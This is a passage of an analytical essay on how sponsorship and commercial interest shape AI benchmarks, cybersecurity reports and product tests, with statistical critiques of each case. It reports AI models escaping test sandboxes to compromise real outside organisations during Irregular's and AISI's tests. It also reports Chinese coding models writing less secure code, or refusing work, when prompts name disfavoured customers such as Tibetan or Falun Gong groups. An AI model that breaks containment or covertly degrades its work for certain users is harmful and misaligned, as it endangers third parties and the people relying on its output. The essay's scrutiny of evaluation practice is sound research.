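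Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly without waiting for questions. It also held back a larger share of Tier 4, a harder set that OpenAI commissioned, keeping 20 of the 50 problems in a private holdout. This gives OpenAI less to study, but the small numbers make comparing scores on the two groups an even weaker check. Two of the problems are public, and the gap between the 20 and the remaining 28 would have to reach about 29 points before it was unlikely to be chance.

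FrontierMath is therefore a clear failure of disclosure, with no demonstrated effect on the scores.

### One firm testing three competitors

Irregular, a company based in Tel Aviv, tests AI models' hacking abilities for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In September 2025 it raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, at a reported valuation of $450 million. Losing any of these three clients could hurt its income and its standing with investors.

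In the summer of 2026, all three developers disclosed that their models had reached the internet during Irregular's tests and, as Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported, had compromised outside organisations. Anthropic found three incidents by searching 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. OpenAI learned of its incident from Irregular on 29 July (OpenAI, 2026). Irregular then had to investigate its own mistake while describing how its customers' models had behaved.

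Irregular blamed human error. Its engineers had invented a company name for one test scenario without noticing that it matched a real internet domain, according to CTech. Irregular admitted that internet access had been "unintentionally made available", CyberScoop reported. It said that models stayed within the simulated environment in the vast majority of cases, and that a few treated the real domain as part of the exercise. It found no evidence that its customers' systems were breached, and promised a white paper on safer testing.

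Security experts criticized Irregular's postmortem. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reported that Irregular had added nothing to the earlier disclosures and had not said how many incidents there were. Anthropic had described three, but Irregular examined only the one involving the matching name. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that Irregular first treated the cases as one incident and then, two paragraphs later, referred to many. He said an outside reader could not check anything in the post.

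Others questioned the company's competence. Irregular had argued that existing monitoring tools were poorly suited to this kind of testing. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec replied that watching what models do is essentially the job, and that Irregular should have solved the problem before selling the service.

That August AISI also reported that models had gone beyond the limits of its tests. It named the models, counted the events, said when it had detected them and committed to an independent review. AISI does not rely on developers' fees, so a critic of paid evaluation would expect it to disclose more than Irregular did, but one comparison is weak evidence that fees explain the difference. Irregular may have signed confidentiality agreements, and it could face legal action from organisations that its tests affected. Either would give it reasons to say little even if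 its clients paid it nothing.

The explanation that Irregular's environment was at fault also suited its clients. OpenAI emphasised the misconfiguration and the reduced safeguards on the models under test. It said it would continue the partnership and contribute to the white paper. This collaboration may be a sensible way to improve testing, but it also means Irregular is working out standards for its own conduct with a customer. This is not evidence that Irregular has softened a finding about a client's model, because the criticism concerns what Irregular published about itself.

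### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The most detailed evidence that developers can shape published results concerns Arena before it had a paid service. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million Arena votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that some developers had tested many unreleased variants under anonymous names, and that only the scores of models they chose to release became public.

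Meta had the most private variants. Singh and colleagues identified 27 before the release of its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, one developer tested 27 variants before releasing one model, which took second place. Google had ten private variants in the first three months of 2025, and academic laboratories had none.

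To measure the benefit, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model without telling Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

Arena replied, correctly, that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. If the margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the 17-point gap is 1.1 times the standard error of the difference. But a developer who chooses the best of several scores exploits this noise. The highest score among 27 equally good variants would average 2.0 standard errors, or about 22 points, above their true score.

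Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. The two figures are compatible because more votes make each score more precise. The highest of 50 scores is on average 2.25 standard errors above the true score, so a gain of 11 points corresponds to a standard error of about 5 points.

New votes after release also reduce the effect. If the winning variant had m votes during private testing and then receives k more, roughly m/(m + k) of the inflation remains, because the new votes are unbiased. With 1,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, a gain of 22 points falls to about 7. Selection therefore helps most at launch, when the ranking gets the most publicity.

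Singh and colleagues' simulation is less convincing than their experiment. In one passage they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and in another a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It also argued that helping developers find their best model is good. That defence applies to the two versions of the larger model, which probably differed in quality.

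The two sides also disputed who had received most of the data from users' conversations, which developers can use to improve their models. Arena said Singh and colleagues had put open models' share at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. Their paper put it at 8.9%, but only for fully open-source models. They reported another 29.7% for open-weight models, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

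Arena denied favouring large companies and said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that its first response avoided the main issue, that companies could test dozens of models and publish only the best one's score. Many of the paper's authors also had a stake, because they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and their own private tests.

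Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several variants and receive the results privately. Arena now marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. To get a score at launch for a model not yet on general release, a developer must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. These rules reduce the benefit of a lucky score, but readers still cannot see how many variants failed.

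Arena started charging developers only after the paper appeared, so this evidence cannot show whether fees affect its rankings. Even without fees, Arena needed the large developers' models, because a leaderboard without the best-known ones would attract few visitors.

### Makers' figures and outside tests

Choosing the best result is common elsewhere too. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that computers can compare meanings. It tested each model with many reasonable instructions. For most models, the score the developer had published was above the median score from these tests. This need not be deliberate, because a developer may report the score from the instruction that worked best during development.

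An older medical case shows how much can depend on a maker's figures. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This measure of accuracy is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

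*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an accuracy of only 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using it. Differences between patients and between definitions of sepsis may account for part of the gap between Epic's figures and these results, so the gap does not measure the effect of Epic's commercial interest. But hospitals that relied on Epic's figures would have expected the model to be much more useful.

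Medicine also has a rare direct comparison of funded and unfunded tests of AI products. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* pooled studies of software for detecting broken bones in medical images.

| Studies | Fractures found | Images without a fracture correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 4 with industry funding | 94% (95% interval 89 to 97) | 86% (83 to 90) |
| 11 without | 89% (82 to 94) | 90% (87 to 93) |

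In the funded studies, the software found more fractures but also raised more false alarms. Given 100 images with a fracture and 100 without, it would miss 6 fractures and raise 14 false alarms at the rates in the funded studies, for a total of 20 mistakes. At the rates in the other studies, it would miss 11 and raise 10, for a total of 21. The funded studies could have used more sensitive settings rather than better software. Chance could also explain the difference, since there were only four funded studies and the intervals overlap. A company could still advertise that its software finds 94% of fractures and leave out the false alarms.

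### Checkmarx and the security of AI-written code

In July 2026 a study funded by Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding flaws in software, reported that AI models write code that works but is often insecure (described in Lagonsin, 2026, *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*). Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report gave 200 coding tasks to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two of Google's Gemini models. The models' code worked 83% to 95% of the time, but it both worked and avoided the flaw that each task tested for only 24% to 36% of the time.

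Kabanov also tried several remedies. Telling the models to follow good security practice added only 1 to 8 percentage points on the more realistic tasks. Asking for an analysis of likely threats before any coding raised the share of secure, working answers to 43% to 49%. A security review afterwards brought it to 47% to 56%, but took four to five times as much computing as generating the code alone.

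Checkmarx said it had not designed the tests or influenced the conclusions. This is easier to believe because Kabanov used two established benchmarks rather than inventing tasks to make the models perform badly. Other researchers can run the same benchmarks to check the results.

But the reported statement does not cover who proposed the question, why Checkmarx chose Kabanov, or whether Checkmarx could have stopped publication, all of which can affect how much influence a sponsor has. The question suits a company that sells security checks. The tasks test for known weaknesses, so the results do not mean that two thirds of ordinary AI-written code is dangerous.

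Checkmarx used the findings to argue that AI coding tools cannot be left to secure themselves. The data support some kind of extra checking, but the improvements came from additional steps by the AI models, not from a trial of Checkmarx's products. Lagonsin called the study independent and named its sponsor three sentences later. The headline did not disclose that a security company had paid for it.

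### What a systematic comparison would need

No published study appears to have systematically compared sponsored and unsponsored evaluations of frontier models the way Cochrane and Oostrom did for drug trials. One obstacle is that few models have results from more than one source. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that only 8 of 40 technical reports on open-weight models included any third-party evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results and found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party.

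Reuel and colleagues identified 181 cases in which several organisations had reported results using directly comparable measures. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. The researchers did not report whether developers' scores tended to be higher. Even if they were, the reason could be a better prompt or more computing power rather than a biased choice.

Researchers would need to know the test settings to tell these explanations apart. Reuel and colleagues looked at 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outsider had published scores. The developers supplied none of the basic settings needed to repeat the tests, and the outsiders supplied 17% of them on average.

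Researchers do have some data to start from. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) matched 824 scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis with scores that developers had reported for the same models and benchmarks. If the differences within such pairs had a standard deviation of 5 points, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting an average bias of 2 points would be

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 5² / 2² = 49.

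Measuring whether sponsorship changes results is harder than measuring how far developers' own scores differ from outside ones. Researchers would have to compare outside evaluators paid by the developer with outside evaluators it did not pay. Both groups would have to test the same version of a model with the same tools, time and number of attempts. The study would also need a record of free access, shareholdings and other business between evaluator and developer, and a list of unpublished commissioned tests. Without that list, it might find no bias among published reports even if sponsors had withheld every unfavourable one.

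Simulations cannot replace these data. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) models developers, evaluators, customers and regulators, and offers the results as hypotheses to test. In the model, a developer's published score on a benchmark can never fall, because only its best result so far counts. That is a reasonable assumption about how companies behave, but the simulation cannot show how often real companies publish only their best results.

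Judgements about risk would be the hardest to study, because each report gives one overall verdict instead of dozens of scores. If half of unsponsored reports were reassuring, and sponsorship made reassuring verdicts 1.27 times as common (the ratio Cochrane found for favourable results in drug trials), researchers would need about 200 reports of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

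## Do cybersecurity risk reports reflect what their publishers sell?

Checkmarx paid an outsider to test AI-written code, but security firms write many of the public reports on cyberattacks themselves. These reports are vendor research, meaning studies that a company conducts and pays for itself on a problem it sells a remedy for. A security firm learns about attacks while protecting its customers, so it holds data that outsiders rarely see. According to *A tale of two cybers*, by Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, it publishes some findings free, sells fuller reports to subscribers, and charges much more for tailored protection.

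The free reports advertise the other two products. A firm can't easily prove that its protection works better than a rival's, because the threat and the quality of a defence are hard to measure. But it can publish a detailed analysis of a dramatic attack, which suggests that its staff are skilled enough to protect the reader's company. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, then a researcher at the security firm Kaspersky, called the intended result a "PR-coup" that attracts subscribers and earns the industry's respect.

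### Attacks on people who can't pay

Maschmeyer and his co-authors expected this kind of advertising to favour attacks that involved a new technique, a prominent victim or a notorious attacker, and to leave out others. Attacks on civil society, which includes activists, journalists and charities, tend not to involve new techniques or prominent victims. Cheap methods often work against such groups, and few of them can afford expensive protection.

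To test the prediction, the researchers collected 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security firms and 71 from independent research centres. They recorded whether each report discussed an attack on civil society, where the victims were, and which government it blamed. The table gives the results for the commercial reports.

| Place of civil society in the report | Commercial reports | Share |
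|---|---|---|
| Main subject | 22 | 3.5% |
| Secondary subject | 30 | 4.8% |
| Passing mention | 30 | 4.8% |
| No mention | 547 | 87.0% |

The governments the firms blamed also fit the prediction. Most threat intelligence firms are based in North America. When they blamed a government for attacking civil society, it was China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent reports blamed those three countries in 6 cases and other governments, including Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia, in 11.

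Civil society is mentioned in 13% of commercial reports, but this figure alone doesn't show that they neglect it, because nobody knows what share of attacks actually target civil society. The independent reports can't be used to estimate that share either. As Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge, research centres choose to focus on civil society, so their reports have the opposite bias.

Reports on a single attacker provide better evidence. APT28 is a hacking group that US prosecutors have linked to Russian military intelligence. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that civil society made up 21% of the targets in one APT28 campaign, second only to governments at 24%. The security firm SecureWorks put the share at 36% in another campaign. Yet only 15 of 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society. Some of the other 42 may have described operations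 without such victims, but a reader of all 57 would have thought that activists and journalists were a minor target.

A second group, Tropic Trooper, attacked Tibetan activists as well as Asian governments and companies. None of the five commercial reports on it mentioned civil society. One, by the security firm Trend Micro, listed a web address containing "tibetnews" among the technical traces of an attack but did not discuss whom the attackers might have wanted to deceive.

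This kind of bias can arise even when every report is accurate, so checking the facts in each one would not reveal it. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks, half against civil society and half against companies and governments. Security firms publish reports on 20% of the attacks on companies and governments but only 3% of the attacks on civil society. Readers then see 100 reports of the first kind and 15 of the second. Civil society appears in 13% of the reports, although it suffered half of the attacks.

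Vendors' interests can therefore lead them to understate threats as well as exaggerate them. Their silence can make the danger to activists and journalists look smaller than it is. Cybersecurity Dive points out that this silence also affects companies that can't afford the paid reports, and that the risk can spread from those companies to others through supply chains.

The researchers had an interest of their own. Deibert directs Citizen Lab, which carried out the investigations behind all three of the paper's case studies, and the paper ends by urging foundations to support more research into such attacks. The authors declared no conflicts of interest, although Deibert's position is one by the medical definition. However, they published their dataset, so anyone can check their count.

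### One answer worth $10 billion

Reports on the cost of cybercrime often rely on surveys, which have a different weakness. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, showed that one or two people's answers can determine most of an estimate. The title refers to surveys in which men report, on average, three to nine times as many opposite-sex partners as women do. The averages should be equal in a closed population with equal numbers of men and women. Most of the difference comes from a few men who claim very large numbers.

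To estimate a country's losses, researchers add up the losses that respondents report and scale up the total:

estimated loss = (N / n) × (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

Here N is the population, n is the number of respondents and each x is one person's reported loss. With a population of 200 million and 1,000 respondents, every reported dollar adds $200,000 to the estimate, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion.

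Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 respondents report a loss, 19 of them $500 each and one $50,000. The reported losses add up to $59,500, which gives a national estimate of $11.9 billion. If the $50,000 claim is invented and that respondent lost nothing, the estimate should be $1.9 billion, so one unverified answer accounts for 84% of the original figure.

Unreported losses are unlikely to cancel out exaggerated ones. Nobody can report a loss below zero, so a victim who forgets a $500 theft lowers the total by only $500, while someone who exaggerates can raise it by any amount. Lies also distort the total more when the crime is rare. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% habitually make things up, half of the reported losses could be made up.

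The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) nearly published such an error in its 2006 survey of identity theft. It discarded two of almost 5,000 responses, one because it did not describe identity theft and the other because it was inconsistent with the record. Including them would have raised the estimate from $15.6 billion to $52.9 billion, in line with the FTC's estimates of $47 billion for 2004 and $54 billion for 2008. The apparent fall in identity theft in 2006 may therefore have resulted more from how the FTC treated a few answers than from a change in what thieves did.

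The FTC doesn't sell security products, so this kind of error can happen without a conflict of interest. But the FTC looked for implausible answers and removed them. A company that sells protection has less reason to question a frighteningly large total.

Florêncio and Herley did not compare vendors' surveys with those by non-vendors, so their paper does not measure a sponsorship effect. The estimates they collected differ too much for commercial interest to be the only explanation. A Cisco employee put losses from cybercrime at $560 million in 2009. The same year, AT&T's chief security officer told a US Senate committee that cybercrime revenues were about $1 trillion. Both companies sold security products or services, yet the second figure is almost 1,800 times the first. Different definitions may explain part of the gap.

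Readers can make a simple check by comparing the mean loss with the median, which is the loss of the middle victim when victims are ranked by loss. In the invented survey above, the mean loss among victims is $2,975 and the median is $500, a ratio of about six. Florêncio and Herley consider a ratio above roughly four a sign that a reliable estimate would need an impractically large survey. A 2007 phishing survey by the research firm Gartner exceeded that ratio, with a mean of $857 and a median of $200. Florêncio and Herley would discard any estimate published without the median or another measure of how concentrated the losses are.

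### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) stated that AI had driven 80% of recent ransomware attacks, in which software locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the paper's four authors belonged to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's business school. The other two worked for Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk, and one of them was its co-founder.

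The working paper listed these affiliations on its title page but had no conflict-of-interest statement. Its recommendations included automated, AI-driven measurement of cyber risk, for which it cited a post on Safe's blog about the company's approach. Gooding's *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (2025) adds that companies pay to join the MIT programme.

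To produce the figure, the researchers decided that certain groups of attackers used AI, then attributed every incident involving those groups to AI without examining the attacks themselves. The table combines the paper's figures for 2024 with the sources it cited when it listed the groups. CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

| Group | Incidents in 2024 | Included in the AI total | Source cited for the group |
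|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes | CISA advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes | CISA advisory |
| Play | 340 | No | None in that list |
| Akira | 314 | Yes | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| Medusa | 199 | No | None in that list |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes | CISA advisory |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | Yes | CISA advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes | Darktrace, a security vendor |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes | Halcyon, a security vendor |
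| Funksec | 74 | Yes | Check Point, a security vendor |
| Total | 2,811 | 2,272 | |

The paper's headline figure, 80.83%, equals the eight included groups' 2,272 incidents divided by 2,811. This method would give the same figure however rarely the groups used AI. If AI had played a part in one in twenty of their attacks, the true share would be about 114 out of 2,811, or 4%.

The total of 2,811 is also misleading. Siegel and colleagues presented it as all ransomware events recorded in 2023 and 2024, but it is exactly the sum of the 2024 incidents for the ten groups in the table. It leaves out every other group, as well as the ten groups' attacks in 2023. Elsewhere the paper describes all ten groups as associated with AI, which would make the share 100%.

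The evidence about the groups was weak too. Gooding reports that none of the cited CISA advisories mentions AI, yet the list relies on them for four groups, which account for 75% of the supposedly AI-driven attacks. The researchers also cited a Microsoft report and a public list of attackers said to use AI. They described WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered, but both were programs from 2017 that spread automatically by exploiting known weaknesses, without AI.

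The figure spread before specialists challenged it. In September, Sivesind (2025) told readers of a security news site in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the figure was not theoretical and came from comprehensive, real-world data. In late October, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". Another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, said its methods made him laugh, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*.

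Beaumont mainly objected that companies that investigate attacks had better evidence. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as saying that these companies still traced most incidents to familiar causes such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. He was describing 2025, and AI models have become much better at hacking since then, but that progress can't justify a count of attacks from 2024.

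MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October, more than six months after the date on its cover. Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, an article on MIT Sloan's website, now has an editor's note explaining that the school removed references to "a working paper that is being updated following recent reviews". The note does not identify an error. The article still warns that attackers regularly use AI, a much weaker claim that needs much less evidence.

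There is no public evidence that Safe asked for a high figure. The MIT researchers also put their names to it, and a striking result could have brought attention to their programme. As with Intel's processor benchmark, nobody responsible for the figure had much reason to doubt it. Checking what share of the individual attacks showed any sign of AI would have exposed the problem.

### Who tests the security products?

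Buyers can also consult laboratories that test security products against simulated attacks. Many of these laboratories charge the vendors whose products they test, either to take part or to advertise the results. A laboratory may also need a vendor's help to set up the product correctly, so the vendor can dispute both the result and the laboratory's right to run the test.

Both kinds of dispute arose between NSS Labs, an American testing company, and CrowdStrike, a security firm that later published a study of the Chinese AI model DeepSeek. CrowdStrike had hired NSS for private testing but objected to its methods and did not want to take part in a public test. NSS tested CrowdStrike's Falcon product anyway. In February 2017 CrowdStrike asked a federal court to stop NSS from publishing the results, arguing that NSS had obtained the software improperly and that the test was incomplete. The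 court refused, and NSS published the results.

In 2018 NSS sued CrowdStrike, two other vendors and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include vendors and testers. NSS alleged that they had conspired to boycott laboratories that did not follow AMTSO's testing standard. AMTSO denied this. NSS settled with CrowdStrike in 2019 and retracted its test results for CrowdStrike's Falcon product, conceding that it had not properly switched on Falcon's preventive features. It later dropped the remaining claims and closed in 2020.

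CrowdStrike had tried to block publication through the courts, but its technical complaint seems to have been justified. The retraction was part of a settlement, so it is weaker evidence for the complaint than an independent repeat of the test. Better rules could have helped both companies by letting CrowdStrike correct the test set-up without giving it control over publication.

AMTSO's standard now tries to do this. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) is a test plan written to comply with version 1.3 of the standard. It covers products that inspect AI models' inputs and outputs and block attacks or leaks of private data. SecureIQLab considered products from 18 vendors, including Google, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks.

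SecureIQLab states that nobody commissioned the test and that it funded the work independently. But vendors must buy the right to use their results in marketing. They will mostly want to do so after a good result, so the laboratory earns more if many products do well. This is a conflict of interest even though no vendor pays for a particular score. AMTSO's standard allows testers to charge vendors for taking part but requires them to disclose how they funded the test and any material conflicts of interest.

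Vendors have two chances to correct mistakes. SecureIQLab starts with each vendor's recommended default settings, and vendors can give feedback on the configuration before the main testing begins. This should prevent the kind of error NSS admitted. After testing, each vendor sees its own preliminary results and has two weeks to dispute them with evidence. SecureIQLab makes the final decision, repeats tests only if it confirms a configuration error, and applies any change in scoring to all vendors.

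A vendor can also ask to withdraw at any time before the dispute period ends, even after it has learned its score. SecureIQLab accepts only three reasons: the product is outside the scope of the test, it is not yet generally available, or publishing the results would not serve the public interest. If SecureIQLab agrees after testing the product, it withholds the score but lists the product as "Tested, not published".

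Like an entry in a clinical trial register, that label lets readers know that a hidden result exists. They can't assume the result was bad, since an unfinished product could receive the same label. The public-interest exception is the most open to abuse because the plan does not define it and SecureIQLab decides when it applies.

These rules make the procedure fairer, but they don't guarantee that the test measures what a buyer needs to know. SecureIQLab does check whether a product gets a misleadingly high score by blocking everything. Eight of its 32 scenarios are harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a staff training document about AI attacks.

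But the plan does not describe running the same attacks without any security product. Many AI models refuse some attacks on their own, so a product could get credit for stopping an attack that would have failed anyway. Neither vendors nor a laboratory that sells them marketing rights has much reason to ask for this comparison, but a buyer would need it to decide whether any of the products is worth the money.

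### When security firms have the only data

Security firms can reply that their critics have no better alternative, and Maschmeyer and colleagues accept much of this argument. They describe commercial reports as by far the largest source of data on cyber conflict, and often the only one. Independent research centres have a fraction of the firms' resources, and the firms' free reports help potential victims defend themselves.

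Vendors' data have also sometimes made threats look smaller, even when the vendors had an interest in publicising a spectacular attack. Early writers on cyberwar expected computer networks to let small groups challenge powerful states. Firms including Symantec and ESET then published technical analyses of Stuxnet, malware that physically damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. Lindsay's 2013 study, which relied mainly on such commercial reports, concluded that an attack of this kind was generally beyond lone hackers, small groups of amateurs and even organised criminals.

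Security firms also have a reputation to protect, because customers may leave if their warnings prove false. This gives them a real incentive to be accurate when a report includes details that rivals can check against their own records, such as malware samples or the internet addresses the attackers used. The incentive is much weaker for estimates of national losses, which nobody can observe directly, and weaker still for omissions. A bank, for example, has little reason to cancel its contract because its security firm failed to report an attack on Tibetan activists.

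## What do security firms' tests of Chinese AI models show?

Outsiders can check a claim about an open-weight AI model by downloading the model and repeating the test, which is rarely possible with a security firm's account of a cyberattack. Many of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Moonshot AI (Kimi). Western businesses use these models mainly because they are cheap. Between November 2025 and October 2026, three firms that sell security or AI services asked whether such models write less secure code for customers the Chinese government opposes. If they do, a company can't protect itself by running the model on its own servers, because the flaws are in the code the model writes.

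All three used persona prompts, which state who the user or customer is, to see whether the model's output changes. The tester gives the model the same programming task many times and changes only a phrase in the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's request. For example, the tester might write that the code is for a bank in Tibet or for a US defence contractor. The customer's identity has no bearing on the task, so the code should be equally secure each time.

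CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reported tests of the model DeepSeek-R1. *What's in America's Code?* (2026), by Booz Allen Hamilton, a large technology contractor for the US government, compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) reported tests of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder by Hirundo, a company that alters AI models to remove unwanted behaviour. None of the three publications names an outside sponsor, so they are vendor research, not commissioned evaluations.

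| | CrowdStrike | Booz Allen | Hirundo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller version of it | Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Qwen3-Coder, 30-billion-parameter version |
| Comparator | Same model with no customer named; two Western models | Same model with a neutral prompt; Claude Opus 4.6 | Same model with a neutral or Chinese customer; Hirundo's altered version |
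| Tasks | 50 | 8 | 1 |
| Scoring | LLM judge, with a human check of 85 answers | Several methods, including a code scanner | Ready-made attacks on the running app |
| Sample | 250 responses per prompt setting | 3,389 runs, with vulnerability scores for 1,016 | 190 apps per named customer |
| Main absolute result | Vulnerable code rose from 19% to 27.2% | Percentage changes only | Hackable apps: 70% for a US contractor, 59% for a Chinese one |
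| Relative rise | 43% | 130%, 20% and 5% for three models, none for Kimi K2.5 | 19% |
| Material released | Trigger phrases | Task prompts and most of the trigger wording | Altered model; the task and attacks were already public |
| What the firm sells | Security software and threat intelligence | AI evaluation and government technology work | Evaluation and alteration of AI models |
| What it recommends | Testing coding assistants where they will be used | Banning untrusted models from government and critical infrastructure | Altering the model's weights |

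### CrowdStrike and DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike ran the full version of DeepSeek-R1 itself instead of using DeepSeek's app, so filters in the app cannot explain the results. It wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security and sent each prompt five times. An LLM judge then rated the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

The answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt named no customer, and 27.2% of the time when it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or about one more vulnerable answer in every 12 requests. The relative increase is 43%, which CrowdStrike called "almost 50%" in the body of its post and "up to 50%" in the introduction.

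Fifty tasks with five answers each make 250 responses per setting. The published rates fit this, since 27.2% is exactly 68 of 250 and 19% is about 48. Assuming that both groups had 250 responses, the size of the gap in standard errors is

z = (0.272 − 0.19) / √(0.231 × 0.769 × 2/250) ≈ 2.2,

where 0.231 is the average of the two rates. This would pass the conventional threshold of 1.96 if CrowdStrike had made only one comparison, but it tested 121 settings.

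The published list of phrases suggests how it arrived at that number. Thirteen settings would name a particular organisation, and the other 108 would combine 12 general descriptions with nine political or geographical ones, counting "none" as an option in each list. One of the 121 is then the baseline, which leaves 120 to compare with it. If no phrase had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one rise this large would be

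1 − (1 − 0.0148)¹²⁰ ≈ 83%.

The Tibet figure is therefore weak evidence on its own. But CrowdStrike also reports significant effects for several triggers, including Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), Uyghurs and Tibet. If these effects were due to chance, we would not expect them to be concentrated in subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

CrowdStrike's data could support a much stronger test. If CrowdStrike combined the phrases as described, each political phrase appears in 3,000 responses. Comparing those with 3,000 responses that lack the phrase could reveal a difference of about 2 percentage points in the vulnerability rate. CrowdStrike could also compare responses to the same task with and without the phrase, which would remove the effect of some tasks being harder than others. Its post includes neither analysis and gives no vulnerability rates for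 most of the triggers.

The Tibet comparison also changes two things at once, because the baseline mentions neither Tibet nor an industrial control system. A fairer baseline would mention an industrial control system but no location, which was probably one of the 121 settings. The post gives baseline rates for two Western models but doesn't show how the triggers affected their code, so readers can't tell whether DeepSeek-R1's response to the triggers is unusual.

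The scoring adds more uncertainty. The LLM judge agreed with a human on 91% of the 85 answers in the check. At that rate it would misclassify 22 or 23 answers in every 250, and the gap is only about 20 answers. Random errors would usually shrink a real gap rather than create a false one. But the errors may not be random, because code for a Tibetan customer may mention Tibet and the judge might score such code differently. CrowdStrike does not say whether it removed such mentions.

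The refusals are clearer evidence. DeepSeek-R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance, and a refusal is easy to recognise without an LLM judge. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning sometimes contained a full plan for the task just before it refused.

CrowdStrike also described a web app, built for a Uyghur community group, that left its administration page open to anyone. Each time CrowdStrike repeated the test, the app had severe flaws, while the flaws in apps for a football fan club were much milder. However, CrowdStrike had deliberately filled the prompt with triggers it already knew about, and it did not say how many times it repeated the test.

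### Booz Allen and the Chinese model that did best

In Booz Allen's tests, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130% when the prompt said that the code was for a US government agency. Of the scores for MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, one rose by 20% and the other by 5%. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

Kimi K2.5 also had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, below Claude's, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Booz Allen acknowledged that Kimi performed best overall, but still said that a model's country of origin affects code quality and that Chinese models produced less secure code in general. The test included only one American model, which is too few to represent a country, and Kimi scored better than that model.

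The claim that three of the four Chinese models wrote worse code for the US government depends on the two small increases. Booz Allen says in its technical appendix that refusals left only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs with a vulnerability score, or about 200 per model across all prompts. It repeated key tests up to 15 times but gives no confidence intervals.

A rough calculation shows how many programs the comparison would need. Suppose that programs for a neutral user contain two flaws on average, and that the flaws occur at random, so that the variance equals the average. For an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase, the number of programs needed in each group is

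(1.96 + 0.84)² × (2 + 2.4) / 0.4² ≈ 216.

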